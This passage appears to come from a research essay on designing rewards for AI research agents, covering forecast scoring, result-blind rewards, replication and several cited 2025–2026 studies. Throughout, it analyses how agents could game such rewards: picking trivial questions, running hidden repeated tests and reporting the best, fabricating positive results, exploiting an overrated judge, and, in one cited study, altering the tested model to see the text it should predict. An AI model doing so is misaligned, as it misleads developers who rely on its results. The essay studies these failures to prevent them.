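Predicting the result better than an outsider shows that the agent has knowledge, but not that the experiment will add any. A developer could instead reward the agent for how much the experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty. This must be uncertainty about the hypothesis rather than the registered event, because an agent could easily register an event that is unpredictable but uninformative, such as whether the last digit of an accuracy score will be even.

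The discussion of null results described a small experiment, with 20 models per group and 15% power to detect a gain of 0.3 points, and a large one, with 234 per group and 90% power. If the probability q that the gain exists is 50% before either experiment, the uncertainty, measured as q(1 − q), is 0.25. On average across positive and negative results, the small experiment would lower this to 0.243 and the large one to 0.069. The large one therefore removes about 26 times as much uncertainty with about 12 times as many runs. An agent rewarded in proportion to the uncertainty removed would prefer one large experiment to a dozen small ones on different questions, whereas a flat reward for each honest null result encourages the opposite.

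The developer would calculate this reward from the plan before the run, so it would not depend on the result. The developer would need independent estimates of the experiment's power and the hypothesis's starting probability, because the agent could gain by influencing either estimate. No published study appears to have tried such a reward on research agents.

### What happened when agents forecast 415 experiments

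*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether agents can predict their own experiments. Kanke gave seven recent papers on language processing, and their code, to six models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of several copies, and proposed five small experiments each time. One attempt failed because the provider refused the request, which left 415 experiments.

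Each registration named one statistic and a threshold for it to pass. Once the agent had committed to its five experiments, it gave the probability that each statistic would pass its threshold and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate executor, either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, then attempted every experiment, including those the agent ranked last. The executor never saw the forecasts or which model had proposed the experiment. It had a single graphics processor for at most 45 minutes. Kanke reran the executor's code on a fresh machine, and this second result determined whether the statistic had passed. Only three experiments produced no result.

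For comparison, a fresh copy of each model made the same forecasts after reading only the paper and the registrations. It could not search the literature or see the code, the agent's reasoning or the agent's forecasts.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Event rate on the other six papers | 0.240 |
| Fresh copy of the same model | 0.198 |
| The agent that designed the experiment | 0.192 |
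| Average forecast of all six models as outside readers | 0.179 |

The agents predicted their results better than the base rate did, but not clearly better than a reader of their plans. The difference between the agents and the reader was 0.006 in the agents' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 in their favour to 0.009 against. A developer who rewarded agents for beating such a reader would therefore have rewarded mostly luck. If the agents had been rewarded relative to the average of all six readers, their net reward would have been negative.

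The result may partly reflect the design, as Kanke acknowledges. Each registration had to be detailed enough for a separate executor to follow, so it may have contained most of what the agent knew. An agent that builds and debugs its own experiment might know more, but it would also have more opportunity to arrange the outcome.

### How the choice of threshold changed the scores

The models set very different thresholds. In 122 of their 140 experiments, Astra and Sol required the bound of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is stricter than requiring the estimate itself to pass. The other four models did this in only 15 of 275 experiments. Among experiments that a panel of AI auditors judged sound, events with the stricter test occurred 22% of the time, compared with 45% for events with a plain threshold.

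This choice alone strongly affects Brier scores. The last column below shows what each model would have scored by always stating its own overall event rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Model | Events that occurred | Agent's Brier score | Score from always stating that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
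| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |

Astra's loss is about 0.10 lower than Fable's. The last column also differs by about 0.09, so most of the gap could come from Astra's events being rarer, and hence easier to predict, rather than from better forecasting. Astra had no reward to gain from making its events rarer, and strict tests are good practice. But a developer who rewarded agents by Brier score would still have rewarded Astra more for its choice of threshold.

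The threshold also makes the registered event a poor measure of an experiment's success. For one paper, four of the proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. But only three of the registered events occurred, because those three proposals required a gap of 5 percentage points while the fourth required 8.

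The reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments whose event did not occur, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. When the event did occur, they found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of sound experiments. Luna's experiments were sound as often as Sol's, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence, compared with 74% of Sol's. Muse Spark's figure was close to Luna's. A forecast reward would not distinguish informative experiments from uninformative ones, because an agent can predict both kinds of result equally accurately.

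### Rankings that followed the order of writing

The agents' rankings were also not clearly better than picking the experiment that the agent had written first. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. It beat the first-written experiment by only three percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15.

Agents tended to write down obvious ideas first and then rank their ideas in roughly the order they wrote them. They ranked the experiment they wrote first at the top 47% of the time. Of the experiments written first, 61% also appeared on separate lists of obvious follow-ups that the models drew up, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The outcome that agents registered occurred in 47% of the experiments they ranked first and 29% of those they ranked last.

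The agents in *rTaste* showed this preference for likely successes without being rewarded for accurate forecasts, and their rankings did not decide which experiments ran. The paper therefore cannot show how a Brier reward would change agents' choices. Such a reward could strengthen the preference, or push agents towards experiments that are almost certain to fail, because confident forecasts of failure score just as well when they are right. AI models also made all the judgements of soundness, value and obviousness, and the auditors who rated value had already seen the results.

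### Accuracy and knowing when to trust it

An inaccurate forecaster can still be useful if it can identify which of its forecasts to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 15 models and human experts in the relevant subfields 405 questions about the outcomes of laboratory experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the experiments came from papers published after March 2025, and the models could not search the web.

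The models answered 14–26% of the questions correctly and the experts about 20%. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since 40% of the questions were multiple-choice with three or four options. The experts, however, could tell which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of the predictability or confidence they reported.

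Training on a Brier score could correct part of this quickly. A model that is right 20% of the time but assigns 90% confidence has an expected loss of 0.65. If it learned to assign 20% every time, its loss would fall to 0.16 and it would be perfectly calibrated. But it would be no better at picking out the predictable experiments, which the experts could do and a laboratory needs to do when deciding where to spend its money. The models in this test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest.

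Newer models are getting better at predicting machine-learning experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that people and AI agents had proposed while working on four research tasks. Each model saw the description of an experiment and the results of the earlier ones in the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. Randomness in training and scoring meant that even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.211.

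The best models had closed half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and that limit, and their error had been falling by about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The true limit is probably higher than 0.211, because Jaffe and Sherburn did not count the variation from a programmer implementing the same description in different ways. Models may therefore be closer to the limit than these figures suggest.

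Asking the agent to predict a number also means that it no longer sets a threshold. The agent can give a range that it expects to contain the result 80% of the time, and the developer can apply the interval score, a penalty equal to the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result misses it. Agents could still favour experiments whose results vary little, but they could no longer improve their scores by moving the threshold.

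In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 spend more time thinking between experiments. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run without being told to. It was about 1.4 times as compute-efficient at reaching the same scores, but the confidence interval included no improvement. The extra thinking also led it to read more widely, so the predictions may not have contributed to any gain.

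### Do an agent's explanations improve the forecast?

If an agent understands why an experiment should work, its explanation ought to help someone else predict the result. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by having the same model forecast the result under three conditions. The model sees the experiment's description alone, the description with the agent's explanation, or the description with an explanation written for another experiment. The agent's explanation earns credit if the forecast made with it is more accurate than both of the others.

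Ning and colleagues did this for 336 planned changes to machine-learning models and could not confirm that the explanations helped. In the part of the study on predicting chemical toxicity, the average forecast error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the right explanation and 0.0202 with an explanation borrowed from a run of the same change with a different random seed. The borrowed explanations were a demanding comparison because they often implied the same effect as the right ones. When a smaller model made the forecasts, the right explanation increased the error from 0.0182 to 0.0202.

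The explanations made the forecasts more consistent. When the model forecast the same toxicity experiment twice, the two answers differed by 64.5% less with the right explanation and by 59.1% less with a borrowed one. A developer who treated consistency as a sign of understanding would have rewarded both kinds of explanation almost equally, although neither clearly improved accuracy.

The forecasts were also too confident. In another part of the study, ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained about half of them. Similarly, the results of Smith's agent fell inside its predicted ranges about half the time. The forecasting model could use a good explanation. Its error fell by 2.6 percentage points when the researchers themselves described a mechanism they knew to be at work.

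Agents rarely made testable predictions unless a form required them. In one experiment, none of 60 ordinary proposals contained all six elements that Ning and colleagues looked for, such as a numerical target and a result that would prove the idea wrong. When the agents had to fill in a card with a field for each element, 59 of 60 included all six, but their forecasts were no better.

### Training on forecast scores

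Several groups have trained language models on forecast scores, but the forecasts were not about the models' own experiments. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to answer a question and state its confidence, q. The method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on q. The same formula protects a company from sabotage. A model that states its confidence honestly earns, on average, the square of its chance of being right, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

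Without the payment for correctness, the model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that combining the payment with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score would not prevent this. If the two were weighted equally, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less, on average, than one that is certainly wrong.

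*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar effect in training. It compared models trained to forecast real events on the Brier score alone with models that were also rewarded for correct answers. The combined reward gave better accuracy with an equally good Brier score on the validation questions. It also reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4%, because the models made low-confidence guesses on hard questions instead. An "Unknown" answer is like a trivial experiment, since the model can be sure how it will be marked. A correct answer is good in itself, but the same remedy does not transfer to research agents, because an experiment's result is acceptable whether or not the registered event occurs.

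Training on the Brier score alone can work on questions that a model neither chooses nor influences. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one model of that size matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents for eight consecutive days on real events as they were resolved, and the agents' accuracy and Brier scores generally improved on a fixed set of 500 questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

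*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% if this training goes on too long, which probably means the model has stopped weighing evidence. It also says that rewarding a model on the one outcome that happened can teach it to write reasoning that justifies a single result. Events forecast at 70% should fail to happen 30% of the time, so a developer can judge such forecasts only across many events.

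*AlphaBet* (2026) shows why success on outside events may not carry over to an agent's own experiments. It divides a forecaster's shortfall from the best possible score into an information gap, which is roughly the evidence the forecaster failed to find, and a reporting gap, which is roughly the evidence it found but didn't reflect in its stated probability. Because the questions are fixed, the best possible score is fixed too, and training can raise the forecaster's score only by closing those gaps. A research agent that writes its own questions can also raise the best possible score by asking easier ones.

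### A second number to game

Smith objected that scoring predictions would give agents a second number to optimise. The objection is correct for an agent that designs the experiment, sets the threshold and runs the code, and the mathematics of proper scoring rules shows why a better formula would not remove the problem. The incentive is also large compared with the other rewards available. When an average AI judge decides whether a plan deserves a reward of 1, choosing a sound plan over an unsound one adds about 0.18 to the expected reward. Replacing an open question with one whose answer is certain cuts the expected Brier loss by 0.25. If the judge were no better at spotting trivial plans than unsound ones, a developer who weighted both rewards equally would be rewarding the agent for asking trivial questions.

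The objection is much weaker when somebody else controls the experiment. A developer can give an agent registered plans written by other agents, with thresholds set by a reviewer, and reward it for accurately forecasting the results that a separate executor obtains. The agent cannot choose an easy question, move the threshold or break the run. The forecasts would lose little accuracy, since outside readers in Kanke's study forecast about as well as the agents that designed the experiments. Models trained to predict research results could also serve as the outside forecasters.

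The agent should still forecast the results of its own experiments, but without being rewarded for the forecasts. A dated, unrewarded forecast shows whether a result surprised the agent that proposed the test, and gives the agent no reason to avoid tests that might surprise it. If agents forecast their own experiments much more accurately than an outsider does, the developer should check the log for private trial runs before attributing the accuracy to insight.

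## Learning which hypotheses are worth testing

An agent learns from its results which of its ideas were good. A result-blind reward stops it from gaining by misreporting those results, but also from gaining by choosing a hypothesis that turns out to matter. Agents have a lot to learn about choosing hypotheses, since in Kanke's experiments their rankings of their own proposals were hardly better than the order in which they had written them. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do learn from results, but some also learned things their developers did not intend.

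### Two plans that earn the same reward

Suppose an agent can study two kinds of change to a language model. Changes to the training data improve the model 30% of the time, and changes to its initial weights improve it 1% of the time, but the agent does not know these rates. It writes equally good plans for both, with 90% power, a 5% false-positive rate and sound controls, then carries them out and reports the results honestly.

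If the agent earns a result-blind reward of 1 per experiment, 100 tests of data changes and 100 tests of weight changes each earn 100, even though about 30 of the data changes work and only one of the weight changes does. The agent could keep testing weight changes forever without losing any reward.

Training that favours attempts with above-average rewards, as Goel and colleagues' method did, teaches the agent nothing when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training method that discards such groups.

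The agent may still remember its results and conclude that studying initial weights is a waste of time, but it has no incentive to act on that conclusion. A judge could create one by scoring plans about data higher, but only if it already knew which questions were fruitful. AI judges that approve most unsound plans are unlikely to know this. If the judge is wrong about a question, the agent's incentive will stay wrong whatever the results show.

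A result-contingent reward of 1 for each positive result teaches the agent that data changes are more worth testing than weight changes. One honest test of a data change earns 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.31 on average, about five times as much as a test of a weight change. But this works only if the agent tests honestly. If it secretly runs 20 tests and reports the best one, data changes earn only 1.4 times as much as weight changes.

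| Kind of change | Ideas that work | Result-blind reward | Result-contingent reward, one honest test | Result-contingent reward, best of 20 hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30% | 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Initial weights | 1% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

### Review before and after the results

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it*, studied how the timing of review affects the questions scientists choose. In their model, a study is valuable if its result changes what other people believe. A scientist who disagrees with everyone else can expect to surprise them, and reviewers of the finished work will reward that surprise. Reviewers of a proposal judge it by their own beliefs, so they do not expect the result to surprise them.

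Suppose other researchers give a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true, but an agent gives it 60%. A decisive experiment will move the others' belief to 100% or 0%. If the experiment's value is the square of that change, a positive result is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and a negative one 0.1² = 0.01. The agent expects a value of 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49, while reviewers who share the others' belief expect 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. For a second hypothesis that everyone considers 50% likely, they all expect 0.25. The agent would therefore test the first hypothesis if it were rewarded after the results, but the second if reviewers rewarded its plan beforehand.

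A result-blind reward should therefore steer agents away from ideas that only they believe in, which is a loss when the agent is right. If the agent is overconfident and the true probability is 10%, such tests are worth only 0.09 on average, and a reward that depended on results would gradually teach the agent to stop running them. However, a fabricated positive result would also earn 0.81, so rewarding surprise gives the agent more reason to cheat on the claims that most need checking.

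In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) ask which results a journal with limited space should print. If readers use the findings to make decisions, the journal should favour results that change their beliefs enough. But the journal must not select papers by their results if readers want ordinary estimates and confidence intervals to remain valid.

Suppose many agents run the small experiment from the discussion of null results, with 20 models per group and a true gain of 0.3 points. If readers see only the significant improvements, those gains will average about 0.8 points, more than two and a half times the true gain. Readers will still have good reason to try the method, but they will overestimate how much it helps.

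A complete log preserves every result, so the developer can keep estimates unbiased and still use the results to decide which ideas to pursue. These two goals conflict only if the results also affect the reward of the agent that reports them.

### Expected information gain

Another way to favour fruitful questions is the reward for reducing uncertainty from the discussion of forecasts. Its standard form, expected information gain, measures uncertainty by entropy instead of q(1 − q). For a hypothesis with probability q, entropy is

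H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which equals 1 bit when q is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain is H(q) minus the average entropy after the result.

If a hypothesis is 50% likely and an experiment has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result would raise the hypothesis's probability to about 95%, and a negative one would lower it to about 10%. The experiment would reduce uncertainty from 1 bit to an average of 0.38 bits, an expected gain of 0.62 bits. If the hypothesis is already 99% likely, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, and the same experiment would remove 0.03 bits on average.

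This measure would distinguish the two plans in the earlier example, because testing a data change has an expected gain of 0.55 bits and testing a weight change only 0.03. But a judge who thought both kinds of change worked 30% of the time would give both plans 0.55 bits.

Information gain also doesn't measure importance. An experiment on whether a model does better on questions with an even number of words could provide 0.62 bits even if the answer were useless. A developer could ask which decisions the result might change and give no credit if there are none, but someone would still have to judge how much each decision matters.

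*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that uses a looser version of this idea. A language model assesses how much "epistemic gain" to expect from each candidate hypothesis. This includes changing beliefs about hypotheses the agent has already explored, finding gaps in its explanations, and narrowing down possible mechanisms. The assessment is qualitative, so the agent does not have to invent probabilities.

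### Training on measured results

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, rewarded a model directly for how well its ideas worked. The model proposed improvements to code that either taught a small model to solve mathematics problems or trained a language model from scratch. A separate system wrote the code, ran the experiment and returned the score. The reward was accuracy on the mathematics task and the inverse of prediction error on the language task. Failed experiments earned zero.

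On the mathematics task, training raised the average accuracy the model's ideas achieved from 25% to 34%. The best idea in each round did not improve, and the original code already reached 48%. The model had learned to propose simple ideas that rarely failed. On the language task, the number of ideas that were one of two common changes rose from 51 of 128 in the first round to 119 of 128 by the end.

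An average reward encourages this. Suppose a simple idea runs successfully 95% of the time and then scores 49%, while an ambitious one runs 40% of the time and scores 65%. Counting failed runs as zero, the simple idea averages 0.47 and the ambitious one 0.26, even though the ambitious one would be the real discovery. Gross and Bergstrom found that review after the results encourages risk, but the scientists in their model gain by surprising people, whereas the AI model here received more reward from a dependable small improvement than from an occasional large one.

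The model had little opportunity to cheat because it submitted only ideas. Si and colleagues also kept the evaluation code for the mathematics task where the executor could not change it. On the language task, early versions of the system had repeatedly altered the model being tested in ways that let it see the text it was supposed to predict, so the researchers made the final test reveal one token at a time. The mathematics score still counted lucky fluctuations as improvements, because it was the highest accuracy at any point during a run.

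Si and colleagues also tried a search in which stronger models, with their weights fixed, read the results of earlier ideas before proposing new ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student solution from a university course (68.8%). On the language task, it cut the training time needed to reach a target from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. The search shows that agents can learn a good deal from results without a reward that depends on them, but it does not show that search is better than training, because the training experiment used different models.

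### Choosing which ideas to run

Another option is to leave the agent as it is and have a second model decide which of its ideas to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 15 candidate programs at each step of a machine-learning task. A language model read the code and the scores of earlier programs, compared the candidates in pairs, and picked one to run. In a second version, an agent first ran five-minute pilot experiments, and the model could use their results.

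On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the agent scored 0.684 with random picks, 0.711 when the model only read the programs, and 0.729 when it also had pilots. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748. Reading alone achieved about 40% of the gain from random picks to running all 15, and reading with pilots achieved about 70%. Both improvements over random picks were only just statistically significant.

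The same language model wrote the candidate programs and chose among them. However, its choices did not affect its training, so training did not reward programs that merely looked good to the chooser. The agent also could not see the answers to the final test.

Foster and colleagues had tuned their method on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. Models that only read the programs picked the better one 65–67% of the time, compared with 79% with five-minute pilots and 84% with four-hour ones. These figures depend on a biased definition of "better". The better program was the one whose best later version scored higher, but the agent that developed those versions had put more work into programs with good first scores. Any record of past research has the same bias if researchers gave up on ideas after one disappointing result.

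Other groups have trained models on past results to predict which of two options will do better. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on 5,000 pairs of programs with known scores. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of past research ideas, and its system reached 63.6% accuracy in a test of how well it generalised. The paper suggests that such a system could also serve as a reward.

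### How much past results help

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that choosing good experiments depends on knowing past results. The paper defines a research world model as one that predicts an experiment's result before anyone runs it. The researchers collected 2,653 results from nine areas of AI research and asked language models to predict how much new changes would help.

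The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains averaged 0.51 across five areas without past results and 0.77 with past results from the same area. In one area, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the worst model with past results (0.64) did better than the best model without them (0.62). Letting one model reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it past results raised the correlation to 0.89.

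Results from other areas helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, because a change that improves one model may harm another. For example, changes similar to one variant of the Muon training algorithm had mostly helped in past experiments. But the new experiment was on a model that already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A simple statistical method that looked for similar past changes wrongly predicted an improvement. The language model predicted the harm almost exactly, even without past results.

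In the earlier example, an agent with such records could learn from other agents' experiments that data changes succeed far more often than weight changes. It could learn this without being rewarded for positive results, as long as the records included the failures.

### Training on predicted results

Lin and colleagues used the predictions of a research world model as a reward. They wanted to train a model to propose better ways of building language models, but calculated that testing a typical 25,600 proposals with real experiments would cost more than $16 million. Instead, they had GPT-6 Sol read 100 real results and predict the gain from each proposal. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, received a larger reward for higher predicted gains, with a bonus for variety and a penalty for repeating earlier proposals.

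At three points during training, Lin and colleagues ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted results and added the real results to what GPT-6 Sol could read, bringing the total to 200 real experiments. After training, the agent's proposals reduced prediction error on new tasks with standard language models by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6 Sol's own proposals. Before training, the agent's proposals had made the models worse on average.

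The agent could not alter any results, but when Lin and colleagues left the original 100 results unchanged, it found proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. GPT-6 Sol correctly ranked 72% of pairs of the agent's proposals at step 16 of training, but only 37% by step 128, which is worse than chance. In one case, it predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help a model called NanoChat, but the change made NanoChat worse. That change grew from 30% to 79% of the agent's training proposals for NanoChat. When the researchers added real results for it, its share fell to 8%.

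With regular updates, GPT-6 Sol still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at step 128. Testing the proposals it rated highest was important because training was about to make those more common. The average gain fell from 17.1 to 10.8 when the researchers tested random proposals instead.

This reward is fixed before the experiment runs, but it still favours experiments that are expected to succeed, and a judge that scores plans can have the same bias. A careful test of a popular method that probably does nothing would receive a low reward, even if a null result would save other researchers a lot of work.

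*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses the same underlying model as both the agent and the predictor. The paper acknowledges that predicted scores may differ from real ones. These differences could be especially hard to correct because the agent and the predictor probably make many of the same mistakes about what works.

### Pilots before full experiments

*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses small real experiments to choose between hypotheses. The system sorts hypotheses into research directions, writes down what each one predicts and runs a pilot for each direction. Only the direction whose predictions best fit the pilot results gets a full experiment. The pilot results cannot support a claim in the final paper, which protects readers from pilots that succeeded by chance.

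These pilots can be very small. In the run Ren and colleagues describe in detail, each used ten news articles. On ten articles each, a method that is 85% accurate would beat one that is 80% accurate only about 62% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Pilots this small would therefore discard many good ideas by chance. Hypotheses that look true are also more likely to pass the filter, so an experiment that would have refuted a popular belief may never get past the pilot.

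No training reward depends on the pilots. If one did, the agent would have a reason to design easy pilots, because a language model both designs them and judges their results. EviGraph traced 38% of the claims in its papers to its own research, compared with 27% for the best competing system, but Ren and colleagues did not test it without the pilots.

### Separating the chooser from the reporter

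In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, the trained model only proposed ideas, and other systems carried them out. A developer could extend this division of labour by rewarding one model for choosing ideas that work and giving a second model a result-blind reward for testing and reporting them. A false positive would raise the first model's reward but not the second's, and the first model could not write one into the report.

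The chooser must not design the test, or it could pick a weak baseline or an easy benchmark. The two models also need separate training, because a single model trained on both rewards may carry habits it learns as a chooser into its reports.

At the leading AI companies, people still seem to make most of the decisions about what to research. Kanke cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

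### Waiting for a replication

A developer can also withhold the reward for a positive result until someone else reproduces it. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for their scientific market, where an agent would receive full payment only after an independent laboratory successfully repeated the experiment. In the earlier example, if the replication also has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the average rewards change as follows.

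| What the agent does | Reward without replication | Reward after replication |
|---|---|---|
| One honest test of a data change | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| One honest test of a weight change | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Best of 20 hidden tests of data changes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Best of 20 hidden tests of weight changes | 0.70 | 0.13 |

Without replication, 20 hidden tests of weight changes earn more than twice as much as one honest test of a data change, but with replication they earn about half as much. Hidden tests of data changes still earn a lot, mostly because they find real effects.

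Replication does not catch every error. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the agent that proposed an idea might collude with the auditor, and in Kim's materials experiment, agents reproduced results that came from a faulty database entry. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) notes that it can also be hard to tell whether a replication has succeeded, especially if it is a smaller version of the original. The paper therefore gives its AI judge the original figure and a full record of the agent's work. The judge rewards good experimental design and faithfulness to the original paper as well as a matching result.

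### Scoring a whole project

Si and colleagues' model became cautious because every failed idea lowered its average reward. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) avoids this by rewarding only improvements on the best score so far. If a project starts at 0.50 and its next four experiments score 0.45, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.70, the agent earns 0, 0.12, 0 and 0.08. The total is 0.20, the difference between the starting score and the best one. The agent can therefore try risky ideas without losing reward when they fail.

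But this also rewards luck, since a score that is high by chance counts as an improvement. In another version, the agent gets a reward only if its final submission passes a separate evaluation that it never sees during the project. It can still use the visible scores to choose its submission, but it gets no reward for a lucky score if the submission then fails.

A developer could score 50 projects together, for example by counting how many of their findings still held a year later. If the total reward stayed the same, each finding would add so little reward that faking one would hardly be worth the risk. But the agent would learn slowly, because a single score does not show which projects were good choices.

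### Free exploration and result-blind confirmation

The developer could instead let the agent explore freely and apply the result-blind reward only to confirmatory experiments. The agent would read its exploratory results, as the models in Si and colleagues' search did, and use them to decide which hypotheses to test. But a flat reward for each confirmatory experiment doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to choose well. At one point per experiment, it could earn 100 points by testing 100 hypotheses that weren't worth testing.

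A developer could solve this by limiting the number of confirmatory experiments and having a separate model choose among the agent's proposals. That model would read a complete record of past results, including the failures, and could also look for tests whose negative results would be informative. Its choices would not affect the agent's reward, so the agent would have no incentive to exploit the model's mistakes. The system would get better at choosing questions as the record grew, even though no agent earned more for a positive result. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such a record would improve the choices, but nobody appears to have tested this combination.
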